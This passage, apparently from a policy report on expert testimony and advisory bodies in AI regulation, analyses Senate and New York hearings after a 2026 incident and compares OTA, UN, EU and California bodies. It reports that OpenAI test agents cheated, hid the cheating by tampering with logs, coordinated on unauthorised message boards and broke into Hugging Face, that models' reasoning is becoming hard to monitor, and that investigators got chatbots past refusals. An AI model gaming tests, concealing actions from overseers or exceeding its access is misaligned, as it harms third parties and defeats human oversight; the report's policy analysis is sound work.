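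An invitation has no legal force. A committee can instead issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear or hand over documents. Anyone who defies it risks prosecution for contempt of Congress. Committees usually try an invitation first, because enforcing a subpoena can take months and an unwilling witness may say very little. They can also request documents by letter. Hawley had sent Altman a letter on 9 September with a deadline of 1 October, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The deadline was the day after the hearing, so the senators may have questioned their witnesses without seeing OpenAI's reply.

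Senate rules normally require witnesses to file a written statement at least a day before the hearing, where each witness gets about five minutes to summarise it. The written version contains most of the detail. In *Advanced Technology* (2023), the Senate Homeland Security Committee's printed record of an earlier hearing, one witness's spoken testimony takes up about two pages and his prepared statement about five. Staff have time to compare a written statement with other documents, but not an improvised answer.

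A committee may put its witnesses under oath, and a witness who then knowingly lies about something that matters commits perjury. Lying to a congressional investigation can be a crime even without an oath. But prosecutors must prove that the witness knew the statement was false, which is close to impossible for a forecast, a policy opinion or "I don't know".

Committee members also speak, usually before the witnesses. Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* is a transcript of a House hearing at which one member warned in an opening statement that AI was writing software faster than human reviewers could keep up. The hearing record includes this politician's warning alongside the experts' evidence.

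Then each member has a few minutes for questions. A short exchange can be informative. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in ways people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. He explained that researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had already seen reasoning that was partly not in English and not fully understandable to people. When Gallego asked how anyone could monitor such systems, Hobbhahn said researchers had no reliable solution yet. But a few minutes are not enough to find out how often this happens, in which models, and what the developers have tried.

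Members also tend to ask about different things. In April 2026, House members met with executives and academics at a roundtable on AI, a less formal meeting than a hearing. AP reported that the members raised federal workers' use of chatbots, pornographic images of real people, the war with Iran and the climate effects of AI, and that one asked whether humanity was engineering its own destruction. A panel that has to cover all these topics in one session cannot discuss any of them in depth.

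After a hearing, members can send further questions in writing, and the answers go into the official record. Members can use these questions to get figures that a witness did not have to hand. The record can be slow to appear. The Senate Commerce Committee's *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2026) is the printed record of a hearing on 10 September 2025, and its pages carry a production date of 9 February 2026. Videos and written statements come out much sooner, so the delay mostly affects people who need an authoritative text of witnesses' answers.

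### What the Senate learnt about the attack

Painter gave the senators the most detailed account. He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents eventually took part in breaking into Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide the cheating, partly by interfering with the logs. Painter described the break-in as an offshoot of that larger effort.

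Painter opens his written statement, which METR published as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), by hoping that policymakers will have reliable facts about what people have "actually observed from AI systems". He could supply such facts because OpenAI had let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spend six days at the company. OpenAI did not pay them. Their figures came from transcripts that OpenAI still holds, so someone else with access could check the figures.

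METR's limited access also restricted what Painter could tell the Senate. According to MeriTalk, the researchers looked mainly at activity from 7 to 13 July. They did not establish when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing, or review how the company had investigated the incident. Yet Hawley's most serious accusation was about what OpenAI knew. He wrote to Altman that the company had known its agents were misbehaving and had let the tests continue, and he called its handling of the test "reckless", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He also complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details from its report.

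None of the five witnesses could tell the subcommittee who knew what and when. An OpenAI engineer on duty that week probably could have, and senators could have checked the answer against internal messages. The hearing therefore gave them a fairly good account of the agents' actions but a poor one of the company's.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI had pointed to this weakness earlier in September, in an article that Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) summarises. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had OpenAI's consent. They proposed a federal body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can demand records and testimony. A Senate subcommittee can demand both too, but it has few staff who could make sense of 70,000 messages between AI agents.

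Ohm was there to explain the law, so he needed no inside knowledge. He told the senators that the rules on negligence, defective products and deceptive business practices might already cover some harm by AI agents. Criminal law is harder to apply, because it traditionally requires proof of a person's intent. He suggested strict liability for deaths, serious injuries and damage to critical infrastructure, so that a company would pay for such harm even if it had not been careless. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also raised the possibility of changing the main federal law against hacking so that victims could sue the developer or user of an agent that attacked them. Any competent lawyer can examine these arguments, so the subcommittee did not have to trust Ohm as it had to trust Painter.

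Gaudette argued that AI mainly makes familiar attacks faster and easier, rather than creating new kinds. He described an attempted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system directed the attacker towards the network that controlled the utility's equipment and quickly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. He added that many small American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks properly.

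### What Kokotajlo saw, inferred and predicted

Kokotajlo was the only former OpenAI employee on the panel, and he had left in 2024, two years before the attack. In his five-minute statement, which he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), he moved quickly between what he had experienced, what he had learnt from others, what he had concluded and what he expected to happen. The table separates these four kinds of claim.

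| Claim | Basis | How a committee could check it |
|---|---|---|
| He forecast the future of AI at OpenAI, and resigned partly because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly | His own experience | Company records, emails and former colleagues |
| AI writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic | Other people's reports | The companies' records of code changes |
| There were several rogue swarms of agents, and METR could investigate only one incident | Other people's reports | OpenAI's logs and METR's terms of access |
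| Tests will soon give almost no evidence of how models will behave in new situations | Inference from models' growing awareness that people are testing them | Comparison of models' behaviour in tests and in real use |
| Companies have about a 50 per cent chance of automating AI research by the end of 2028 | Forecast | The outcome, and the pace of progress until then |
| Companies that manage it will run swarms hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face | Forecast | The outcome |

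Very little of this is eyewitness testimony. Kokotajlo can say what OpenAI was like in 2024, but he knows about the summer of 2026 from the same kinds of sources as other well-informed outsiders. He partly made up for this by quoting Dan Selsam, a researcher still at OpenAI, who had written that he barely looks at raw code any more and struggles to engage deeply with his models' explanations of their work. Selsam was describing his own work, so a committee that wanted first-hand evidence could invite him.

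The reports that Kokotajlo relied on mostly support him. METR did spend only six days at OpenAI. Its researchers noted that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and that the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure had continued after 13 July, but the review covered neither. Kokotajlo went a little further when he told the senators that METR was "only allowed" to investigate one incident, and compared it to an investigator at Jurassic Park barred from asking about the other dinosaur escapes. The review's limits are well documented, but they do not show whether METR asked OpenAI for more and was refused.

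Kokotajlo based his inference about testing on a real and worrying case. He said that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had apparently received some alignment training, which is meant to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, and had scored reasonably well on alignment tests. This is good evidence that a reassuring score can be wrong, but the senators would have needed the scores and later conduct of many models to know how often. His prediction that tests will soon be worth almost nothing is much stronger than a single failure can support.

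He called the 50 per cent figure a personal guess. His earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred in its first year.

According to LaCasse, Kokotajlo also recommended that companies be much more transparent, including by disclosing to third parties their incident logs and how they divide their computing power. He proposed reducing the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use for AI research and development from around half, a figure he based on recent estimates, to something like 10 per cent. Whether that is wise depends on how one weighs the benefits of faster progress, and his years at OpenAI give him no special authority on that question. But he offered officials a useful way to tell restraint from public relations, saying that if companies really slow down, their progress towards automating research will slow measurably.

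### Altman in 2023 and 2025

Serving executives have the current knowledge that Kokotajlo lacked, but they speak for their companies. Altman's testimony is the best-known example of this problem. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that an American or global agency should license powerful AI systems and be able to "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". Two years later, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring developers to have their systems vetted before release would be "disastrous". When a senator asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, should set AI standards, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

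At the 2025 hearing, Altman said he still thought that some policy was good, but as he had learnt more about how the world works, he had become "more afraid that it could go too far". This explanation is plausible, since people do change their minds about regulation when they see more of it, and he would probably have encountered official delays in two years of leading a fast-growing company. But it is hard to test because he did not say which events had persuaded him.

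The political climate had also changed. In 2023 senators mostly wanted to know how to restrain AI. In 2025 the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, asked whether America would keep its tradition of entrepreneurial freedom or adopt the "command and control policies of Europe". An executive who wanted good relations with whoever was in power would have answered much as Altman did both times.

A more cynical explanation is that OpenAI was following its commercial interests. A licensing system might have suited it in 2023, when it was well ahead and smaller rivals would have struggled with the paperwork. By 2025 it faced strong competitors, and it could have lost customers to them if each release had been delayed by some months. Asking for an agency also carries little risk when Congress is unlikely to create one.

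The difference between the two proposals explains part of Altman's change in position. Someone can consistently support licensing a handful of extremely powerful systems and oppose requiring official approval for AI products in general. But that difference does not explain his coolness towards voluntary standards from a federal agency, which would have been far milder than the licence he had proposed.

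By September 2026 OpenAI had changed its position again and was asking Congress for mandatory national safety rules, built around requirements it said it already met, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). The change fits the theory that the company follows the political climate, but also the theory that it learns from experience, since its own agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. Internal papers from 2023 and 2025 might show which is right. Without them, senators can safely treat an executive's view on regulation as the company's preferred policy on that date, and should expect it to change.

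Because Altman spoke in public, anyone can compare the two transcripts, and the next senator who questions him can ask about the difference. An oath would not have helped, because both statements were opinions.

### Executives and former insiders in New York

At a hearing on 5 October 2026, the New York City Council heard from both current AI executives and former insiders. All 51 members could take part, a format the council had not used since 2022, according to Gioino (2026) in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*. Speaker Julie Menin had called the hearing to consider a package of AI bills, including whistleblower protections and a city-run "kill switch" for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google sent representatives.

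The council rarely issues subpoenas, but it subpoenaed two of the three former insiders, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner. They may still have been willing to testify. Kokotajlo had spoken in the Senate only five days before, and a witness who worries about an old confidentiality agreement may welcome a legal order to testify.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, testified voluntarily. He had resigned from Anthropic the month before, warning publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. His most quoted claim at the hearing was that humanity is "more likely than not" to lose control of AI on the current path, possibly causing human extinction. His evidence about his own job was more valuable. He said that at the end of his time at Anthropic he had been working to automate himself, that AI now writes most of the code at these companies, and that people no longer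 check it very carefully. The council could follow up on the last point by asking Anthropic what share of its code changes a person reads before they take effect, how long the reading takes, and whether that share has fallen.

Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. He also testified that he had opposed a contract between Google and the Pentagon that, he said, contained no restrictions against "killer robots or mass spying". He sent Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, who Turner said had not finished evaluating them when Google signed. This was the most checkable testimony of the day, because it could be compared with the emails, the 25 pages and the date of the contract, and the two executives could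 give their side.

Menin asked the executives to quantify the risk of a worst-case catastrophe. Dugan's Wall Street Journal report on the hearing quotes Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, as answering "I don't know". Dwyer added that it did not matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". The other companies could not give a figure either, according to Gioino.

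No experiment measures the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, and the former insiders' numbers are personal judgements too. An executive who confidently said "0.3 per cent" would have told the council less than Dwyer did. But her answer is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI does. If a 1 per cent chance is unacceptable and the company does not know whether the chance is higher, one would expect it to explain why it keeps building more powerful models. Dwyer's explanation was that the technology should reach as many people as possible so that they can benefit from it. This is a reason to accept some risk, so the size of the risk still matters.

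Menin might have learnt more by asking about things that OpenAI either has or does not have. She could have asked whether anyone at the company had ever written down an estimate, what result would make it stop training a model, and who would make that decision. A witness would be much less comfortable answering "I don't know" to those questions, and Menin could then have asked the company to find out.

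OpenAI's choice of representative also affected the evidence. Lawmakers asked Dwyer about reports that the company had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. She said that she had not been involved in the decision and did not know whether that was the reason, but that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation. Her answers may well have been truthful, but a company can send someone who does not know the answer, so a committee that needs it has to name the person it wants to hear from.

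The former insiders were better sources on events inside the companies, but the executives had more authority to say what their companies would do next. For example, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta said they supported outside evaluation of their models. The council can hold them to that, but Coxon and Turner cannot make commitments for their former employers.

### Closed briefings

Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September 2026, two weeks before the "Rogue AI" hearing. The Next Web reported beforehand that it would last an hour and have three speakers. The scheduled speakers, none representing an AI company, were Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who worked at Google until 2023 and has since become one of the field's most prominent critics; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for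 greater caution; and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach.

In a private briefing, a senator can ask a basic question without looking foolish on television, and an expert can admit doubts that an opponent might quote if they were raised in public. Experts may also be able to discuss confidential matters. A lawmaker who wants to understand a subject may well learn more from an hour of this than from an afternoon hearing where members question witnesses in five-minute turns.

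Outsiders cannot correct what speakers say in a closed briefing. If a speaker in a public hearing gets a number wrong, the company concerned can point it out the same evening, but a senator may believe an error from a closed briefing for years. Private briefings also usually leave no public transcript and involve no oath, so lawmakers can learn from them but cannot rely on them in public to establish a fact. A senator who later says "the experts told us" is asking the public to trust both the experts and the senator's memory.

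The Next Web described the three speakers as people with no direct stake in how Congress writes the rules. They have no reported financial stake, but Tegmark's organisation exists partly to change those rules, and he and Hinton hold broadly similar views. No informed opponent was present, so senators had to find the weak points in the argument themselves.

The Senate's private AI Insight Forums in 2023 gave senators access to leading technology executives but did not lead to much legislation. Senators asked the executives which rules they could accept. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, also formed a bipartisan working group, which in 2024 recommended spending at least US$32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it. Congress has done little to follow up, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

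### Does testimony change laws?

Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You collected data on 74,082 congressional committee hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018 for *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023). They compared the kinds of witness that committees invited and how much analytical information each kind provided. They found that partisan considerations affect how much committees turn to outsiders and which outsiders they choose. The data end before the current generation of AI and cover where Congress gets its information, not how it uses it.

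The effect of testimony on laws is harder to measure because committee chairs often invite witnesses who already agree with them. A bill that resembles a witness's advice might have looked the same without the testimony. A researcher would need to compare drafts from before and after a hearing, look for wording that came from a particular statement, and ideally find similar bills that never had a hearing.

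Around the time of the 2026 "Rogue AI" hearing, Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced plans for an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents commit hacking. Ohm had recommended stricter liability, but the hearing probably did more to publicise the idea than to produce it, since Hawley argued for liability himself throughout and two senators from different parties rarely agree on a bill so quickly. According to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), the session ended without agreement on next steps, although several senators backed Painter's call for more public reporting of AI incidents.

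The same doubt applies to a hearing that the Senate Commerce Committee held a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Senator Maria Cantwell used a point from the testimony of Asad Ramzanali, a technology policy specialist at Vanderbilt University, to argue for a strong federal testing system. His testimony may have improved her argument, but it almost certainly didn't give her the idea, since she had already asked about federal AI standards at Altman's hearing in 2025. In New York, too, Menin proposed her bills before the council heard the witnesses, so their testimony could influence only later amendments.

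Insiders have more clearly influenced what lawmakers pay attention to, sometimes before testifying. Coxon announced his resignation on social media on 8 September. Hawley's letter to Altman, dated the next day, mentioned that three Anthropic researchers had said publicly that week that AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade. AP also thought lawmakers were responding partly to Coxon. But Hawley's main stated reason was OpenAI's own report on the attack, and he might well have opened the investigation anyway.

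In November 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, announced that one of the Homeland Security Committee's first hearings in the new Congress would deal with the risk of AI to national security and critical infrastructure. She will have evidence from the Government Accountability Office, which investigates on behalf of Congress and has no stake in the outcome. At her request, the office had covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that all four at first refused to help, but that within 12 hours each had produced information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack. OpenAI replied that the investigators had tested an older version of ChatGPT and that its safeguards had improved considerably since. The committee could ask the office to repeat the test on the current version before the hearing.

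## Expert advisory bodies

For sustained advice, governments turn to advisory bodies, which are groups of experts who inform them but cannot make rules. A hearing lasts a few hours, and the committee may never see the same witnesses again. Members of an advisory body have months to check each other's claims, and if the body is permanent, they can correct themselves the following year. They must also answer the questions in the body's mandate, whereas a witness can skip an awkward subject.

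An advisory body's mandate also limits which questions it can examine. According to the UN's *FAQ*, its scientific panel on AI examines only the non-military domain, so it cannot advise governments on autonomous weapons.

The UN and the EU both consider expertise, geography and gender when they choose their AI experts, but neither requires a mix of views on how dangerous AI is. Krishna and Morgan's model of two experts suggests that such a mix matters most, because a second adviser who leans the same way as the first adds nothing.

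A list of members at the front of a report can also hide disagreement. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) carries a notice that the content represents "a broad consensus" and that no member is expected to endorse every point. Readers can tell from this that some of the 40 members may disagree with parts of the report, but not which members or which parts. The US Supreme Court, by contrast, publishes the reasons of judges who dissent.

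### Advisers who make policy

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, studied the committees that advise American regulators on chemicals and medicines. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990) she argued that the scientists on these committees help shape policy as well as supply facts. The committees mostly deal with what she called regulatory science, which is research done to answer a regulator's question, often under a deadline and without settled standards for judging evidence. The advisers therefore have to decide how much evidence is enough. Two of them can agree that a chemical has a 30 per cent chance of causing cancer and still disagree about whether the evidence is "sufficient", because one worries more about the disease and the other about a needless ban.

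The dispute over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, shows how a scientific judgment can also decide who bears a risk. In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to ban Alar because animal studies suggested that it caused cancer. The agency's scientific advisers judged the studies too weak, so the agency dropped the ban and asked for better ones. Early results from the new studies also pointed to cancer, and the manufacturer stopped selling Alar for food crops in the United States in 1989. The advisers' verdict sounded purely scientific, but it left people who ate apples to bear the risk while the new studies ran.

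Jasanoff still thought a good advisory committee could produce "serviceable truth", meaning knowledge sound enough to support a decision without making people at risk wait for a certainty that may never come.

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes advisers by how they affect the range of choices. He compares them to people whom a visitor asks for somewhere to eat. An issue advocate narrows the options by recommending one restaurant, while an honest broker hands over a guide to all the restaurants and lets the visitor choose. In AI policy, an advocate might say that the evidence shows governments must license frontier models. An honest broker would set out several options, including licensing, disclosure rules, liability and no new law, with the likely effects of each. Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to advisers who present a political preference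 as though the science required it.

He also thinks honest brokering usually takes a group, since few people know all the options well. Jasanoff's findings suggest that even a group cannot do it perfectly, because someone must still decide which options to include. Including or omitting an international pause on AI development, for example, influences the reader. Still, readers can more easily notice a missing option when they are given several options than when they are given a single recommendation.

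### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Pielke uses as an example, came close to his ideal. Congress created it in 1972 to study the effects of new technologies and closed it in 1995.

A study by the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, decided which studies went ahead. OTA's staff then assembled a separate panel for each study, with specialists, companies and campaigners who often disagreed. The panel criticised drafts but did not have to approve the final report, so the staff did not need to weaken findings to win everyone's agreement. The report normally set out several policies and their likely consequences without choosing between them. OTA published about 750 reports and shorter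 papers. Its board could, by majority vote, subpoena witnesses and documents, a power that none of the main bodies now advising governments on AI has.

The Republicans who won control of Congress in November 1994 had promised to cut Congress's own spending, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which cost about US$22 million a year, was an easy target. Critics said that it duplicated the work of other research bodies and that its big studies, which often took 18 months or more, could arrive after the vote they were meant to inform. Some also thought it leaned towards the Democrats, partly because it had doubted that President Reagan's planned missile shield would work.

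Defenders reply that OTA saved far more than it cost. They credit one study of the Social Security Administration's plans to buy computers with saving US$368 million, almost 17 years of OTA's budget. Nobody can verify that figure, because nobody knows what the agency would have bought without the study. The criticism that OTA was slow is better founded, although its staff also briefed committees during their studies.

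Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had become neutral largely to survive, since it worked for committees and members of both parties. This strategy brought it many users in Congress, but apparently too few members were willing to fight for its budget. Congress has since rebuilt part of OTA's capacity in the Government Accountability Office, which set up a science and technology team in 2019. But senators still had no equivalent of OTA to go through the agents' messages when they held their hearing on the Hugging Face attack.

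### Four current bodies

The table compares four bodies that have advised governments on frontier AI.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it may see | What it produces | Who must respond | Latest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The UK government commissioned it; over 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers | Published research and reviewers' comments | A yearly synthesis and shorter updates | Nobody | Full edition, February 2026 |
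| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Published research and outside experts' help | Yearly reports and thematic briefs | Nobody | Brief on the Hugging Face attack, 21 September 2026 |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Also company documents, if the Commission agrees to request them | Advice and formal alerts | The Commission's AI Office must decide on each alert | Special meeting, 9 October 2026 |
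| California working group | The governor chose three leaders | Published research and feedback on a draft | One report | Nobody | Final report, 17 June 2025 |

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park in 2023. Its secretariat is in the UK AI Security Institute, according to a press release from the report, but the chair, Yoshua Bengio, and his writers decide what it includes. Bengio and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that reviewed the 2026 edition. The companies could correct mistakes but not veto findings, and they did not have to share information they preferred to keep private. The published list of countries that nominated advisers includes China but not the United States, where most of these companies are based.

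The United States also opposed the UN panel. The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The members came from more than 2,600 applicants and serve for three years. They must disclose their interests, and UN officials may not review their findings.

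Disclosure has not ended doubts about their independence. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The direction of any resulting bias is unclear, because some early backers of OpenAI and Anthropic also fund research on the dangers of AI. The panel's first brief was critical of OpenAI. The UN's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked in the Hugging Face attack. It also raises a more serious concern, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions.

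The brief also mixes fact and policy in the way that Jasanoff described. The panel may not prescribe policy, yet it suggests that AI safety may now be a matter of nations' shared security, not only of how companies run themselves. This is a judgement about who should be responsible, which no experiment could establish, and a government that accepted it would have a reason to negotiate with other governments instead of leaving the problem to companies.

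The EU panel is the only one of the four with a formal role in enforcement. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models in the EU's 2024 AI Act. Under Article 90 of the act, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is powerful enough to fall under the act's stricter duties. The act presumes that a model is this powerful if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

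Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the panel member leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 of its 60 members, to request a developer's documents. The AI Office then weighs the request against the developer's trade secrets. If the Commission obtains the documents, only the lead member and up to two colleagues may read them. An alert requires a majority of the whole panel, or 31 votes. If an alert depended on confidential documents, at least 28 of the members voting for it would have to rely on what the members who had read them reported, which would recreate in a small way the information gap that the panel exists to close.

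The AI Office has two weeks after receiving a complete alert to decide whether to investigate. It can pause this deadline by asking for more information, and it can close the alert. The regulation expressly requires the office to give reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but not when it closes an alert. The panel can therefore force the office to make a decision, but not to investigate or explain itself publicly.

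The Commission set up the panel late. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until August 2026, when the Commission would gain its full investigative powers. It appointed the members only on 1 June 2026, so the panel could not send alerts for the first ten of those twelve months. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of AI models. By 5 November the Commission had listed no alerts on its page about the panel. It may have received one without publishing it, since the regulation does not expressly require it to publish alerts.

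National quotas were another worry. EU and neighbouring countries insisted that nearly all of them have a member on the panel and that four fifths of the members be their citizens. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply a specialist in advanced AI, and wanted the Commission to recruit people who had tested frontier models from outside the companies. The quotas did not keep such people out. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who testified to the Senate, is on the panel as a German. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, has one of the places for other nationalities. Members may have worked for a developer in the past, but during their term they may not work for one or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

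The four bodies are less independent than they look. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, belongs to the EU panel and reviewed California's draft. California's two lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, also wrote for the Safety Report, and at least three other contributors to that report are on the EU panel. This overlap is understandable in a young field with few specialists, but officials should not count agreement among the four bodies as four separate confirmations, for the reason Goldman gave about experts who follow one another.

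### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California offers the clearest example of an advisory report influencing a law. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener covering models whose training cost more than US$100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. The bill would have required developers of these models to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors every year. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm.

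Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, though smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether models were used in risky settings. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on better evidence. He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to help provide that evidence.

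Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and her start-up had money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against it, so the bill's supporters could reasonably have expected the group to recommend little. But the group published a draft in March 2025 and invited comments, and its named reviewers included Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had both supported the bill. The final report summarises the criticism and the changes that followed, so readers can see some of the disagreement that a statement of consensus would leave out.

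In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify", without taking a side on any particular bill. They argued that a state need not wait for harm to occur before acting. Because the science of testing AI is immature, they said, officials should also use simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries. They recommended rules that would produce better evidence for later rules. Such rules can quickly reduce the information asymmetry between developers and the state, and may slowly reduce scientific uncertainty too.

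Wiener had already introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. About three weeks after the final report, he added requirements for AI developers to publish safety information and report incidents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

| What the group recommended | Did SB 53 adopt it? |
|---|---|
| Publish safety and security practices and tests before release | Yes |
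| Publish how developers acquire training data | No, though a separate 2024 law requires a summary |
| Publish information about effects after release | Mostly no |
| Report harmful events to the government | Yes, for the most serious incidents |
| Protect whistleblowers | Partly; the main protections cover staff who work on the gravest risks |
| Encourage outside evaluation | Partly; developers must disclose their use of outside evaluators but need not use any |
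| Give outside testers legal protection, or "safe harbour" | No |
| Keep the thresholds for coverage up to date | Partly; a state department recommends changes each year, but legislators must make them |

The statute's opening findings mention the working group, and Newsom's office said that the law built on its recommendations, which is unusually direct evidence of influence. But most of what became law did not originate with the group. Safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection were all in SB 1047, and Wiener had put the whistleblower clauses into SB 53 before the group released its draft. He also knew which parts Newsom had rejected. The bill briefly regained a requirement for outside audits, starting in 2030, but lost it before the final vote.

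The group probably contributed most by identifying which parts of SB 1047 could survive. Newsom could hardly dismiss transparency rules as unfounded after experts he had chosen supported them. Li's support carried extra weight because she had opposed the bill.

### Are consensus reports too slow?

A panel of forty scientists takes longer to agree on a text than one scientist takes to write it, and its members may agree only by leaving out the most alarming or most reassuring points. Maria Ressa, co-chair of the UN panel, said the panel was deliberately cautious and required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

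The panel's July report cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, a figure for task length that was right on the day of publication would be too low by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 after six months and 3.3 to 8 after a year. An extra update halfway through the year therefore removes much of the error.

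Experience with the Safety Report led Bengio, Clare and Prunkl to the same conclusion. They wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report. The first update came out on 15 October 2025, nearly nine months after the first edition, followed by another on 25 November and the next full edition in February 2026. The UN panel also issues briefs between its yearly reports. It released its brief on the Hugging Face attack as an "advance unedited version", which gave governments the findings sooner but in less polished form.

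That brief came out 62 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The panel had little to assess for the first 36 of those days, because OpenAI and the outside investigators did not publish their reports until 26 August. In this case, the panel waited longer for access to the facts than the 26 days it then needed to agree on them.

Updates do less to reduce caution, because a finding that must satisfy the most sceptical members will often be milder than what most members believe. In climate science, for example, *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), by Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues, criticised the UN's climate panel for giving a numerical range for sea-level rise that left out possible rapid changes in the flow of the ice sheets, which scientists did not yet understand well enough to agree on. A reader who looked only at the numbers could easily have thought the risk from these changes was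 small, when it was unknown.

The Safety Report sometimes avoids this by giving a range. Its 2026 edition draws on outside forecasts and says that by 2030 AI progress could slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically. Few experts would disagree, but this gives little help to an official choosing a budget. Officials would learn more if each panel also published the spread of its members' own probabilities, given anonymously if necessary. They could then see whether a cautious sentence reflected what most members thought or only what a few holdouts would accept.

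## Evidence supplied by industry, and the risk of capture

Officials who write AI rules also receive evidence directly from the companies those rules would cover. They would be foolish to refuse it, but a regulator that hears mostly from industry may end up with rules that suit the industry better than the public. Regulatory capture is a lasting bias of this kind caused by the industry itself.

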